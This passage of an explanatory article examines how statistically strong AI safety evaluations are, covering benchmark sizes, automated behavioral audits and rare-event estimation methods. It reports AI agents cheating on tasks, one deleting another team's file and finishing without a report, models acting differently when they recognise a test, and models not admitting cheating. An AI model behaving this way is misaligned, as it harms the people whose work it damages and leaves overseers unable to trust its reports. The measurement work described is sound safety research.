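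| Suite | Items | Chance of detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent | Chance of a clean pass at 1 failure in 1,000 | Upper bound after a clean pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9 percent | 78 percent | 1.2 percent |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7 percent | 67 percent | 0.75 percent |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6 percent | 59 percent | 0.57 percent |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3 percent | 12 percent | 0.14 percent |

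The same model would pass every test in StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, 73 percent of the time. All the suites except XSTest are long enough for a clean pass to rule out a failure rate of 1 percent, so they can support a modest claim about one model. They are much weaker at showing that a new model is safer than the last. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests. A developer who halved a 1 percent failure rate and tested for the improvement with AdvBench would miss it more than three times in four.

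The calculation distinguishes suites only by their number of items, so these figures don't measure the suites' quality. Kaur assumed the failure rates, guided by sparse published estimates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam, so neither end of the range comes from a test of harmful answers. SafetyBench's 2,100 questions are also split evenly across seven categories, and a clean pass on the 300 questions in one category lowers the upper bound on the failure rate there only to 1 percent.

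The simulation treated the two models' results as independent, although both models would normally answer the same prompts. If their scores had a correlation of one third, pairing the results would raise AdvBench's chance of detecting the improvement slightly, to about 30 percent. Similarity among prompts makes a benchmark less informative. If AdvBench's prompts came in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would be equivalent to about 153 independent prompts, and the upper bound after a clean pass would be about 1.9 percent.

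### What developers disclose

Readers can do such calculations only if they know how many trials the testers ran and how many failed. In a preliminary review, Kaur looked for these numbers in nine documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta describe their models. Only one harm rate in the nine documents had an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents reported how strongly failures on related prompts are correlated. The newest dates from May 2025, so the review does not show whether disclosure has improved since then.

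Exact counts can still leave the failure rate unclear. The 2023 model card for Claude 2 gives the number of flagged prompts (4 of 328) but not the number of bad answers. The rate per prompt is 1.2 percent, with an exact interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. The rate per answer can be narrowed down because the card reports that about half of the model's five answers to one flagged prompt were bad. If a single bad answer was enough for a flag, between 5 and 18 of the 1,640 answers (five per prompt) were bad, or 0.3 to 1.1 percent. Dividing 4 by 1,640 gives 0.24 percent, which is below that range.

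### Automated behavioral audits

AdvBench and HarmBench test a model's answers to fixed requests, whereas many current tests of conduct involve long conversations or tasks. In Anthropic's automated behavioral audits, one AI model plays the user, often simulates the tools and files too, and tries to draw out misconduct over many turns. Another model then scores the transcript. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such audits, in October 2025 with 111 starting instructions, each describing a situation for the auditing model to act out.

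Each conversation is an adaptive search and so counts as one trial. If all 111 instructions led to clean transcripts, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.7 percent. Running each instruction ten times would give 1,110 transcripts, but this would lower the bound to 0.27 percent only if transcripts from the same instruction were no more alike than transcripts from different ones. Either bound would apply only to conversations with this auditing model, which is used to provoke failures, and not to ordinary use.

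The November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports some audit results as the share of transcripts above a cutoff. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives an example. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge then rates from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect its choices. The share of transcripts rated 6 or higher was 43 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model.

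With 100 independent transcripts per model, that 7-point difference would be about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000, it would be more than three standard errors. Reliably detecting a difference of this size takes about 760 independent transcripts per model, and more if many of them start from the same situation. A few hundred transcripts can therefore establish that a behavior is common but may be too few to show that it has increased.

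Anthropic also makes much broader claims, but it doesn't base them on audits alone. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown, meaning dangerous aims that affect behavior across many situations without anyone having noticed. The report supports this with experience from earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, an analysis of how these models were trained, and an alignment assessment that includes the audits. Based on the assessment alone, the report calls such misalignment only "unlikely".

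This caution is statistically sound because audits are better at finding widespread problems than narrow ones. An audit needs 59 clean scenarios to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, misconduct that appears in 5 percent of scenarios. It needs nearly 3,000 to rule out misconduct that appears in one scenario in 1,000. Both figures assume that the model does not behave better when it recognizes a test. Anthropic acknowledges that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

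### Gray Swan's 25 scenarios

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests that includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

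Gray Swan defines the cheating score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8 percent, which it could have gotten by cheating in one run out of five in a single scenario. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score, 62.8 percent. Faisal writes that Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of scenarios, but 0.8 percent of 25 scenarios is a fifth of one scenario.

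A score of about 4 percent can come from very different behavior. The table assumes five runs of each scenario and counts a scenario if the model cheats in it at least once.

| Behavior in the test | Cheating score | Scenarios with cheating | 95 percent interval for the share of such scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cheats | 0 percent | 0 of 25 | 0 to 14 percent |
| Cheats in one run of one scenario | 0.8 percent | 1 of 25 | 0.1 to 20 percent |
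| Cheats in every run of one scenario | 4 percent | 1 of 25 | 0.1 to 20 percent |
| Cheats in one run of each of five scenarios | 4 percent | 5 of 25 | 7 to 41 percent |

(GPT-6.2 Sol's score of 1.1 percent is impossible with exactly five runs per scenario, so some scenarios must have several variants.)

The difference between the third and fourth rows matters to a developer because a model that always cheats in one scenario may have a single flaw that engineers can fix, whereas occasional cheating in five scenarios suggests a broader tendency. The difference also affects the error bars. Faisal gives an interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, which is about right if the model occasionally cheats in several scenarios. If all its cheating came from one scenario, an interval that allowed for the choice of scenarios would run from zero to about 12 percent.

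Twenty-five scenarios are enough to separate the best models from the worst. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is nearly 59 points, which is more than five standard errors even if each model either always cheats or never cheats in a given scenario. The gap between Astra and the two Claude models is much less certain. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 0.8 percent from one of 4.1 percent takes about 340 scenarios per model if each scenario is run once, or somewhat fewer if the models tend to cheat in the same scenarios.

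The scores are also not rates of cheating in real work, because nobody has shown that the 25 scenarios occur in the same proportions there. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) extends the results in its headline from low-stakes tasks to high-stakes ones. This claim has some support from outside the tracker, in research Anthropic published in August 2026, where models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. Testing the claim directly would require versions of the same scenarios with different stakes.

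The percentages from Gray Swan's results and Anthropic's audits can't be pooled, even though Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Gray Swan counts runs in which an agent cheated, whereas Anthropic counts transcripts that a judge rated above a cutoff.

### Why many runs can still be a small test

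*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three versions of the instructions. The study audited 1,518 runs, which is one run for each combination of model, task and version. Cheating fell from 33.0 percent of runs to 8.5 percent as the instructions against it became stricter, and this average result is convincing because each version had 506 runs. The study also reports that some instructions increased cheating in four models, but each model had only 23 runs per version. Two extra runs with cheating would raise a model's rate by about 9 percentage points, which could easily happen by chance.

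The way auditors look for cheating can matter more than either number. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful runs under the plain instructions, compared with 3.4 percent in an earlier audit, the Meerkat study. The models and methods differed, so the two figures don't measure a change over time, but the gap is too wide for sampling error to explain. Asking the models is not a good alternative, because Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

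AISI's test gives exact counts, which most of the older disclosures lacked. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 percent. Those counts give a 95 percent interval of about 11 to 17.5 percent if the runs are independent. The interval would be wider if the same tasks were run repeatedly.

Public competitions have much larger counts but raise the same problem. Gray Swan reports 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million attempts from its red-teaming competitions, where people try to make models misbehave. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded. They averaged about 133 successes each, many of which probably reuse the same trick. For a claim about how easily a new attacker could succeed, the number of participants is a better guide to the sample size than the number of attempts.

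### The defense of small suites

People who build small suites can fairly reply that they are looking for failures to fix, not estimating a rate. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, compares safety tests to laboratory experiments, which can be sound and informative under their own conditions without supporting a broader claim. Anthropic uses test results to choose safeguards and decide what to address in the next round of safety training. For these purposes, 25 detailed scenarios may be more useful than thousands of short prompts, because engineers can read every transcript and see where the agent went wrong.

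A confirmed failure in a test of any size is also evidence that the model can behave that way. Kaur puts the strength of this evidence at 1/ε, where ε (epsilon) is the chance that the testing procedure would report a reproducible failure in a model incapable of one. If that chance is 1 in 100, the odds that the model is capable of the failure become 100 times higher, no matter how many other trials it passed.

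A few failures led Anthropic to change a broad judgment. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. These incidents were relevant even without a precise failure rate because they showed behavior that the earlier assessment had considered less likely.

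But the defense doesn't extend to a clean result. If testers chose the scenarios because they were likely to provoke failures, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in real use. It is even less informative after a developer has trained the model to fix failures the suite found, because it may show only that the model has learned those scenarios. Fresh scenarios avoid this problem, which is why Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some test sets under controlled access. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for the same reason.

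### What a reader needs to weigh a clean result

Arawjo observes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies mostly draw error bars of one standard error on each side, often without a label. Such bars contain the true value only about 68 percent of the time and are about half as wide as a 95 percent interval. Anthropic labeled some of its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". If that means resampling the answers to each problem, the bars reflect random variation in the answers but not the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

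Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries, including the decision threshold and how much the test prompts differ from real ones. Most readers could judge a clean result from far fewer entries. They need a definition of failure, which Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* also recommends, and the few numbers in this invented example.

| What the report gives | Example |
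|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | The agent deletes files that belong to someone else |
| Where the scenarios came from | A random sample of real tasks that involve shared files |
| Number of distinct scenarios | 200 |
| Runs of each scenario | 5 |
| Failures, and the number of scenarios in which they occurred | 0 failures in 1,000 runs, so 0 of 200 scenarios |
| Known failures that the judge caught | 45 of 50 |

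If all 1,000 runs were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3 percent. If runs of the same scenario always had the same result, only the 200 scenarios would count, and the bound would be 1.5 percent. Kaur asks testers to publish both a bound that treats runs as independent and one that allows for related runs, because the correct bound usually lies between the two extremes.

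The judge in the example caught 90 percent of known failures, which raises the more cautious bound to about 1.7 percent. That rate is based on only 50 known failures, so the true detection rate could be as low as 78 percent, which would raise the bound to 1.9 percent. The developer can therefore claim that the agent deletes other people's files in fewer than about 2 percent of such tasks. A reader who knew only that the agent passed 1,000 runs might have assumed a limit of 0.3 percent.

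For an adaptive audit, the report should also give the number of separate searches and how often such searches succeed against models known to be unsafe and models known to be acceptable.

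## How rare failures can be measured with fewer trials

Random sampling is wasteful for measuring a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. To see about 50 failures, a tester has to run 500,000 trials, and nearly all of them will be passes that barely change her estimate. She can run fewer trials if she oversamples cases that are likely to fail and then corrects her estimate for the oversampling, as in the simulations of self-driving cars in hostile traffic. Since 2024, researchers have adapted such methods to language models.

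### Importance sampling

Call the deployment distribution P. Instead of drawing from P, the tester draws from another distribution, Q, which contains more of the failure-prone cases. She gives each result a weight of P/Q, which is how often the case occurs in real use divided by how often it occurs in the test. A case that she tests 500 times as often as it occurs gets a weight of 1/500. With n trials, her estimate is:

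failure rate ≈ (1/n) × (sum of P/Q over the trials that failed)

A chatbot might fail only when users ask about stopping a prescribed medicine. If these conversations make up 0.1 percent of use and the chatbot fails in 10 percent of them, its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester uses half of her 1,000 trials on these conversations, so each of those trials has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 50 fail, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, the correct rate. The number of failures would vary by about 7 from one test to the next, so the standard error is about 14 percent of the rate. Plain sampling would need about 526,000 trials for the same precision.

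The tester also has far fewer answers to check. If the judge flags every failure and 1 percent of good answers, her 1,000 trials produce about 60 flagged answers for a person to reread, compared with about 5,300 under plain sampling. Rereading is essential because an ordinary conversation has a weight of about 2, so one false alarm in such a conversation would raise the estimated failure rate from 1 to 21 in 10,000.

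How much a given Q helps depends on two quantities. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that can be written as:

(standard error / failure rate)² = [(1 − r)/r + d/r] / n

Here r is the share of test trials that fail, and d measures how unevenly Q favors different failures. It is zero if Q makes every failure more frequent by the same factor. In the example, r is 0.05 and d is zero, so the right-hand side is 19/1,000 and its square root is the 14 percent above. An ideal Q would draw only failures, in their real proportions, and a single trial would then give the exact failure rate. But constructing that Q requires already knowing the rate.

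### How a precise estimate can miss most failures

Suppose the chatbot also fails in 10 percent of conversations about children's medicines, which make up 1 percent of use, and the tester does not know this. The true failure rate is then 11 in 10,000. Her other scenarios come from a collection that contains almost no such conversations, so she draws one from Q only once in 10,000 trials. In 99 tests out of 100 she sees none of these failures, and she reports a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 14 percent. In the remaining test one such failure turns up with a weight of 0.01/0.0001 = 100, and the estimate rises to 10 percent. Statisticians call the method unbiased because these estimates average out to the true rate, but somebody who runs the test once will probably get an estimate far below it.

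The standard check on the weights misses this problem. Testers compute an effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), which is low when a few large weights dominate the result. In the 99 misleading tests, all of the roughly 50 failures have the same weight, so their effective sample size is as high as it can be. Yang and colleagues use this check to tune their method, but they warn that observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

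One protection is to draw part of the test at random from real use. If the tester draws half of her trials this way, no weight exceeds 2, and she can expect about five conversations about children's medicines, though the chance that at least one of them fails is only about 40 percent. Even if all 500 ordinary trials pass, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate in the rest of use is 0.6 percent, sixty times the rate she reports. The 14 percent standard error therefore applies only to failures she knew where to look for. To show that the system fails less than once in 10,000 conversations in the rest of use, she would need about 30,000 trials from that part of use with no failures.

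### Rare situations and rare answers

In the medicine example, the tester samples over situations. Researchers can also fix the prompt and sample over the model's possible answers. This measures the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to that prompt shows the unwanted behavior. Testers need a method that works on one prompt at a time when failures are rare answers to ordinary prompts, but they have to sample over situations when failures come from a few rare prompts.

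Work on rare situations in language models began with Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They gave random inputs to three tiny models with one, two and four layers, each of which always picked its most likely next token (a word or part of a word), and estimated how often a particular token would come out. To check their estimates, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight input distributions. The target tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes this setup and reuses the data.

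Wu and Hilton used importance sampling methods to search for inputs that produced the target token, and weighted those inputs by how likely they were. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no such input, so the estimate was zero. Their other method used the models' activations, the internal numbers from which a model computes its next token. It split each activation into a part that made the target token more likely and a remainder, then combined every part with every remainder, so a thousand observed activations yielded a million combinations. But the calculation treats the two parts as independent, which they are not, and it tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities. For a safety test, overestimating the probability of a rare failure is usually less harmful than estimating it as zero.

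### Measuring the risk of a single prompt

Repeated answers to the same prompt can reveal failures that a normal test misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT to five open models without disguising them. They collected one answer to each request by choosing the most likely word at every step, and then 10,000 answers by picking words at random according to the model's probabilities. An AI judge scored the answers.

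| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 percent | 99.5 percent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 percent | 74.0 percent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 percent | 63.9 percent |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 percent | 27.1 percent |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 percent | 17.9 percent |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the middle column but differ by ten percentage points in the last. The last column counts requests rather than answers, so it is not a failure rate. It is also very sensitive to judge errors, because a judge that wrongly flagged 1 good answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of the requests. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rarer than this. If the judge erred equally often on every model's answers, false alarms could account for at most 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's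 74 percentage points.

These counts took more than three million answers per model. To reduce the number, Angell and colleagues drew answers from a less safe version of the same model, which they made by shifting its activations. The weight of each answer is the probability that the original model would have written it, divided by the probability that the less safe version would. An answer with a probability of 1 in a million from the original and 1 in 10,000 from the less safe version gets a weight of 1/100. Both probabilities are products over all the tokens in the answer:

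weight = (ratio for token 1) × (ratio for token 2) × … × (ratio for the last token)

If the less safe version differs too much from the original model, a few answers get huge weights and the estimate becomes unstable. Angell and colleagues therefore considered a range of less safe versions, including some that blended in the original model's word probabilities or switched to the original partway through an answer. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the version expected to give the least variable estimates, then applied it to all the requests.

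Most of the method's estimates from 1,000 answers per request agreed with estimates from 10,000 answers by the original model. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison becomes uncertain at about that level, because even ten failures in 10,000 answers are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. It also leaves out requests for which the original model produced no failures. Some of the method's estimates were far below 1 in a million, which 10,000 answers from the original model are too few to confirm.

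Their other experiment is closer to ordinary ethical conduct. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B 20 harmless but leading questions that might draw out sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 that might get the models to make things up. Another AI model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for the unwanted trait, and an answer counted as a failure if it scored at least 50 on both. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size tested. Its advantage was greater for sycophancy, which was much rarer than making things up in both models. Angell and colleagues chose leading questions because the failure rate on a typical prompt would have been too low to check by plain sampling. The results therefore show that the method works on these traits, but they don't measure how often users encounter them.

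Even an exact elicitation probability for one prompt is weak evidence about other wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another AI model paraphrase 309 of the StrongREJECT requests 25 times each, without aiming to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28 percent with the worst paraphrase. The highest of 25 estimates will tend to be too high, but plain sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers much sooner. They also used these estimates to forecast the worst result among new prompts, which requires separate assumptions about how risk varies from prompt to prompt.

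### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting methods reach a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If L₁, L₂ and so on are increasingly severe levels of bad behavior, ending with the failure itself, the failure rate is:

P(failure) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ given L₁) × … × P(failure given the last level)

The tester runs a first batch of trials, keeps the worst tenth, and makes new trials by varying the ones she kept. She discards any variation in which the system behaves better than it did in all the trials she kept, then keeps the worst tenth of the new batch. Four stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 independent trials in each stage, the standard error would be about 19 percent of the rate. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 trials for the same precision. Nine stages would reach 1 in a billion with an error of 28 percent. Real errors are larger because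 variations on the same trial resemble one another.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this to prompts, using only the models' outputs. They looked for answers at least 20,000 tokens long, which waste computing time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the longest tenth of answers in the first batch had at least 878 tokens. In the next two batches, the cutoffs for the longest tenth were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the answers in the last batch passed 20,000. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 trials, in which plain sampling would be expected to produce only about one such answer. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3 percent.

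Those rates do not describe real use, because the test prompts are little like what people write. To give every prompt a known probability, Eshra and colleagues generated random points and used a small "surrogate" model to turn each into a string of 40 tokens. The provider's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts to Claude. Some estimates also depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. The open model Nemotron Nano 9B gave overlong answers to 55 percent of prompts built from its own tokens and to 0.9 percent of those built from another model's. In four settings where the researchers also ran plain sampling, the average of five runs of their method fell within the 95 percent interval from plain sampling. They do not claim that the method is accurate for rarer events than those.

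Parulekar and Liu used splitting to improve on Wu and Hilton's methods. They score activations by how far the target token is ahead of or behind the model's best alternative. At each stage, they discard the lowest-scoring activations, copy the rest and change the copies slightly, keeping them close to activations that real inputs produce. Their estimates were less biased than those from Wu and Hilton's activation method, and much less likely to collapse to zero than those from importance sampling over inputs. On a measure that penalizes over- and underestimates equally, their estimates had the smaller error in all three models. Wu and Hilton's activation method did better on measures that penalize underestimates heavily, because it tended to overestimate.

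Neither activation method is reliable enough to estimate the probability of a single rare event. Their errors varied from one target token to another by factors of about 4 to more than 1,000 (0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude). The reference values are also uncertain, since an event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, but that uncertainty cannot explain so large a spread. Parulekar and Liu's activations may also not correspond to any possible text, in which case the method counts "failures" that no user could cause.

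### Splitting within an answer

A language model writes its answer token by token, so testers can also split an answer partway through. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers to the same prompt and give each an equal weight, which is its share of the total probability. At set points they group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. They then copy answers in groups with few members and drop some from crowded groups. If one unfinished answer with a weight of 1/1,000 becomes four, each copy carries 1/4,000, so the group's total is unchanged. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the finished answers that fail. Every word comes from the original model, so testers need neither a less safe version nor P/Q weights.

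Fragments of an answer are hard to sort early on, when there is little sign of whether the answer will become harmful. Liu and colleagues sort early fragments by the model's activations and switch to a harmfulness score once there is more text to judge. Poor sorting makes the estimate more variable but does not bias it.

They first tested the method on a small model trained on children's stories, measuring how often it continued one story with toxic text. The reference rate was 1.24 in 100,000. With 14,336 answers per run, the average of 40 runs was within 5 percent of this rate for the three best versions of the method and 35 percent above it for Angell and colleagues' method. The averages are weaker evidence than these percentages suggest, because both they and the reference rate are imprecise. The reference rate rests on 13 failures in about a million plain answers, so the true rate could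 be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000, and the 40-run averages have standard errors of about 25 percent or more.

The variation between runs, which is more informative, was about 2.0 in 100,000 for the best version, compared with 3.7 for Angell and colleagues' method and about 2.9 for plain sampling with the same number of answers. Liu and colleagues therefore put the saving over plain sampling at about 2.2 times. This gain is modest, and the error of a single run is still larger than the rate it is meant to measure.

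They also tested six kinds of harmful request on two larger models, in five runs of 1,024 answers each. The table gives the results for three of the six on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Kind of request | Reference from 10,000 plain answers | Weighted ensemble (error) | Angell and colleagues' method (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59 percent | 2.23 percent (14 percent) | 1.79 percent (31 percent) |
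| Hate and harassment | 3.79 percent | 3.19 percent (16 percent) | 2.13 percent (44 percent) |
| Illegal goods | 0.25 percent | 0.31 percent (26 percent) | 0.57 percent (129 percent) |

Failures on the first two kinds of request are common enough to measure with plain sampling. With 1,024 answers, its standard error would be 16 to 19 percent of the failure rate, and the weighted ensemble's runs varied by at least that much. For illegal goods, plain sampling's standard error would be 62 percent of the rate, while the weighted ensemble's runs varied by only 27 percent. The weighted ensemble therefore seems to help where failures are rarer, but five runs on a few prompts are not much evidence.

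Importance sampling can miss failures when the definition of failure changes. In another test with the story model, Liu and colleagues generated answers to measure very toxic stories, then widened the definition of failure to include milder ones and reused the same answers. The reference rate rose from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000. One version of the weighted ensemble estimated 28.5, but Angell and colleagues' method estimated only 12. Its less safe model had been tuned to produce the worst stories, so it wrote milder ones too rarely. Definitions of ethical failure change often, so developers who use importance sampling should expect to draw new samples when the definition changes.

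### Reaching rates of one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on events as rare as about 1 in a billion among a model's answers to a fixed prompt. Their method, iterative unalignment, gradually changes a copy of the model so that the event becomes more frequent. It also penalizes the copy for moving too far from the original, because the copy would otherwise learn only a few ways to produce the event. They ran it on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion).

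Most of the events were a particular token appearing in a short text, which made accurate reference values possible. A model computes a probability for every token at each step, whether or not it picks that token. The researchers added up the target token's probabilities along each text until it appeared, so they could measure extremely rare events without waiting for them to happen. For the rarest events in both models, with rates down to about 1 in a billion, the reference values had standard errors of only about 1 percent.

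The goal was to come within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95 percent of runs. On GPT-2 Small, reaching it took about 1,100 texts on average for events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token texts, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. The total computation, including training the altered copy, fell by a factor of about 950. Across all 60 events below 1 in 10 million on that model, 128 texts after training typically gave estimates within a factor of 15 of the true rate in 95 percent of runs. That precision would be poor for a failure rate of 1 percent, but it may be enough for a developer to tell whether to expect one failure a year or one a day.

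Training the copy took 38,400 texts, which makes the method wasteful for more common events. In a test that required three words in a fixed order, it needed more texts than plain sampling when the event's rate was 1 in 10,000, slightly fewer at 3 in 100,000, and about one thirty-fifth as many at 1 in 800,000. Allowing the words in any order made the task harder because the copy had to preserve the many ways the event could occur. The method then reduced the number of texts needed by a factor of about 11 at most. Deception may be harder still because it can take so many forms.

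Another method rewrites complete answers and needs no altered copy of the model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly cut off an answer at a random point and let the model finish it again, accepting or rejecting the new version to favor rare outcomes. They used this to measure how often a story model wrote text that was hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their token events, it worked at moderate rates but produced no events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, even with 1.38 times the computing budget.

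### What these methods need and where they have been tried

| Method | What varies | Access required | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Model weights | Harmful answers, sycophancy, invention |
| Liu and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Activations, or only a score for unfinished answers | Toxic stories, harmful answers |
| Yang and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Model weights | Particular words, profanity |
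| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs | Activations | A particular next token |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts | Outputs only | Overlong or repetitive answers |

Outside testers rarely have the weights of commercial models, so most of these methods are available only to developers. Importance sampling over kinds of situations doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it does require the frequency of each kind in real use. If the medicine conversations made up 0.3 percent of use instead of 0.1 percent, the estimated failure rate would triple. Developers have the data to measure these frequencies and could publish them, as OpenAI did for conversations that show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Outside testers could use the published frequencies to weight their results without seeing any private conversations.

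Splitting also needs a score that rises as behavior approaches failure. The length of an answer works well because every long answer passes through all the shorter lengths. Ethical failures may not develop gradually. A model can write an honest report up to the one sentence in which it lies. A judge that scores only pass or fail also provides no intermediate levels. Scores from 1 to 10, like those in Anthropic's audits, would provide them, but mild misbehavior may not be a step toward severe misbehavior.

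Yang and colleagues suggest a method that does not need a graded score for the failure itself. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, testers can train the altered copy to issue delete commands more often and still count only complete failures. Some trials will be wasted on harmless or unsuccessful deletions, which adds time but does not bias the estimate. A more serious problem arises if the search signal leaves out some kinds of failure, such as overwriting data instead of deleting it. The altered copy will then rarely produce those failures, and the estimate will probably be too low.

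All of these methods rely on a judge, and rare-event methods can make judging unusually hard because the less safe version of a model may write odd or incoherent answers unlike those on which testers checked the judge. A coherence requirement, like the one Angell and colleagues used for sycophancy and invention, can screen out some of these answers. If the judge misses a subtle kind of deception, the estimate will leave it out, whichever method in the table testers use.

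None of the five studies measured failures in long agent tasks. Each weight in importance sampling is a product of one ratio per token, so the weights become harder to control as the output grows. If the original model gave each token in a 500-token answer a probability 2 percent higher than the altered model did, the weight would be 1.02^500, or about 20,000. Yang and colleagues' longest texts had 50 tokens, while an agent may write many thousands in one task. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, but they have not tested the formula, and it also requires a model of how the user would reply.

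Importance sampling over situations is the most practical of these methods today for measuring ethical failures. A developer who knows that certain conversations are rare and risky can test them heavily, weight the results by how often those conversations occur, and use the remaining trials on a random sample of ordinary use.

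## How failures at large scale can be forecast from small tests

Importance sampling over situations works best when testers already know which conversations are risky. A deployed model also receives prompts that no tester thought of, and the worst is usually worse than anything in the test. This happens even if test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, because a larger sample contains rarer cases. If one prompt in 50,000 makes a model fail half the time, a test of 1,000 prompts has only a 2 percent chance of including such a prompt, while a million real prompts include about 20.

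A test without failures can still show a risk of failure at larger scale. Two prompts that both passed may have very different elicitation probabilities (the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behavior), such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion. Several prompts near 1 in 1,000 suggest that others have even higher probabilities. Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise with the number of prompts regularly enough to extrapolate to larger scales.

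### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest prompts

The testers first measure the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test and convert it to a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p but has no upper limit, whereas p can't exceed 1. The testers then take the ten highest scores and estimate S, the share of all prompts that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, S is about 1/1,000 for the highest score, 2/1,000 for the second and so on. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of S falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises:

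log S = a × score + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. The testers fit a and b to the ten points by least squares. To find the score that one prompt in n reaches, they set S to 1/n, which makes log S equal to −log n:

−log n = a × score + b

score = −(log n + b) / a

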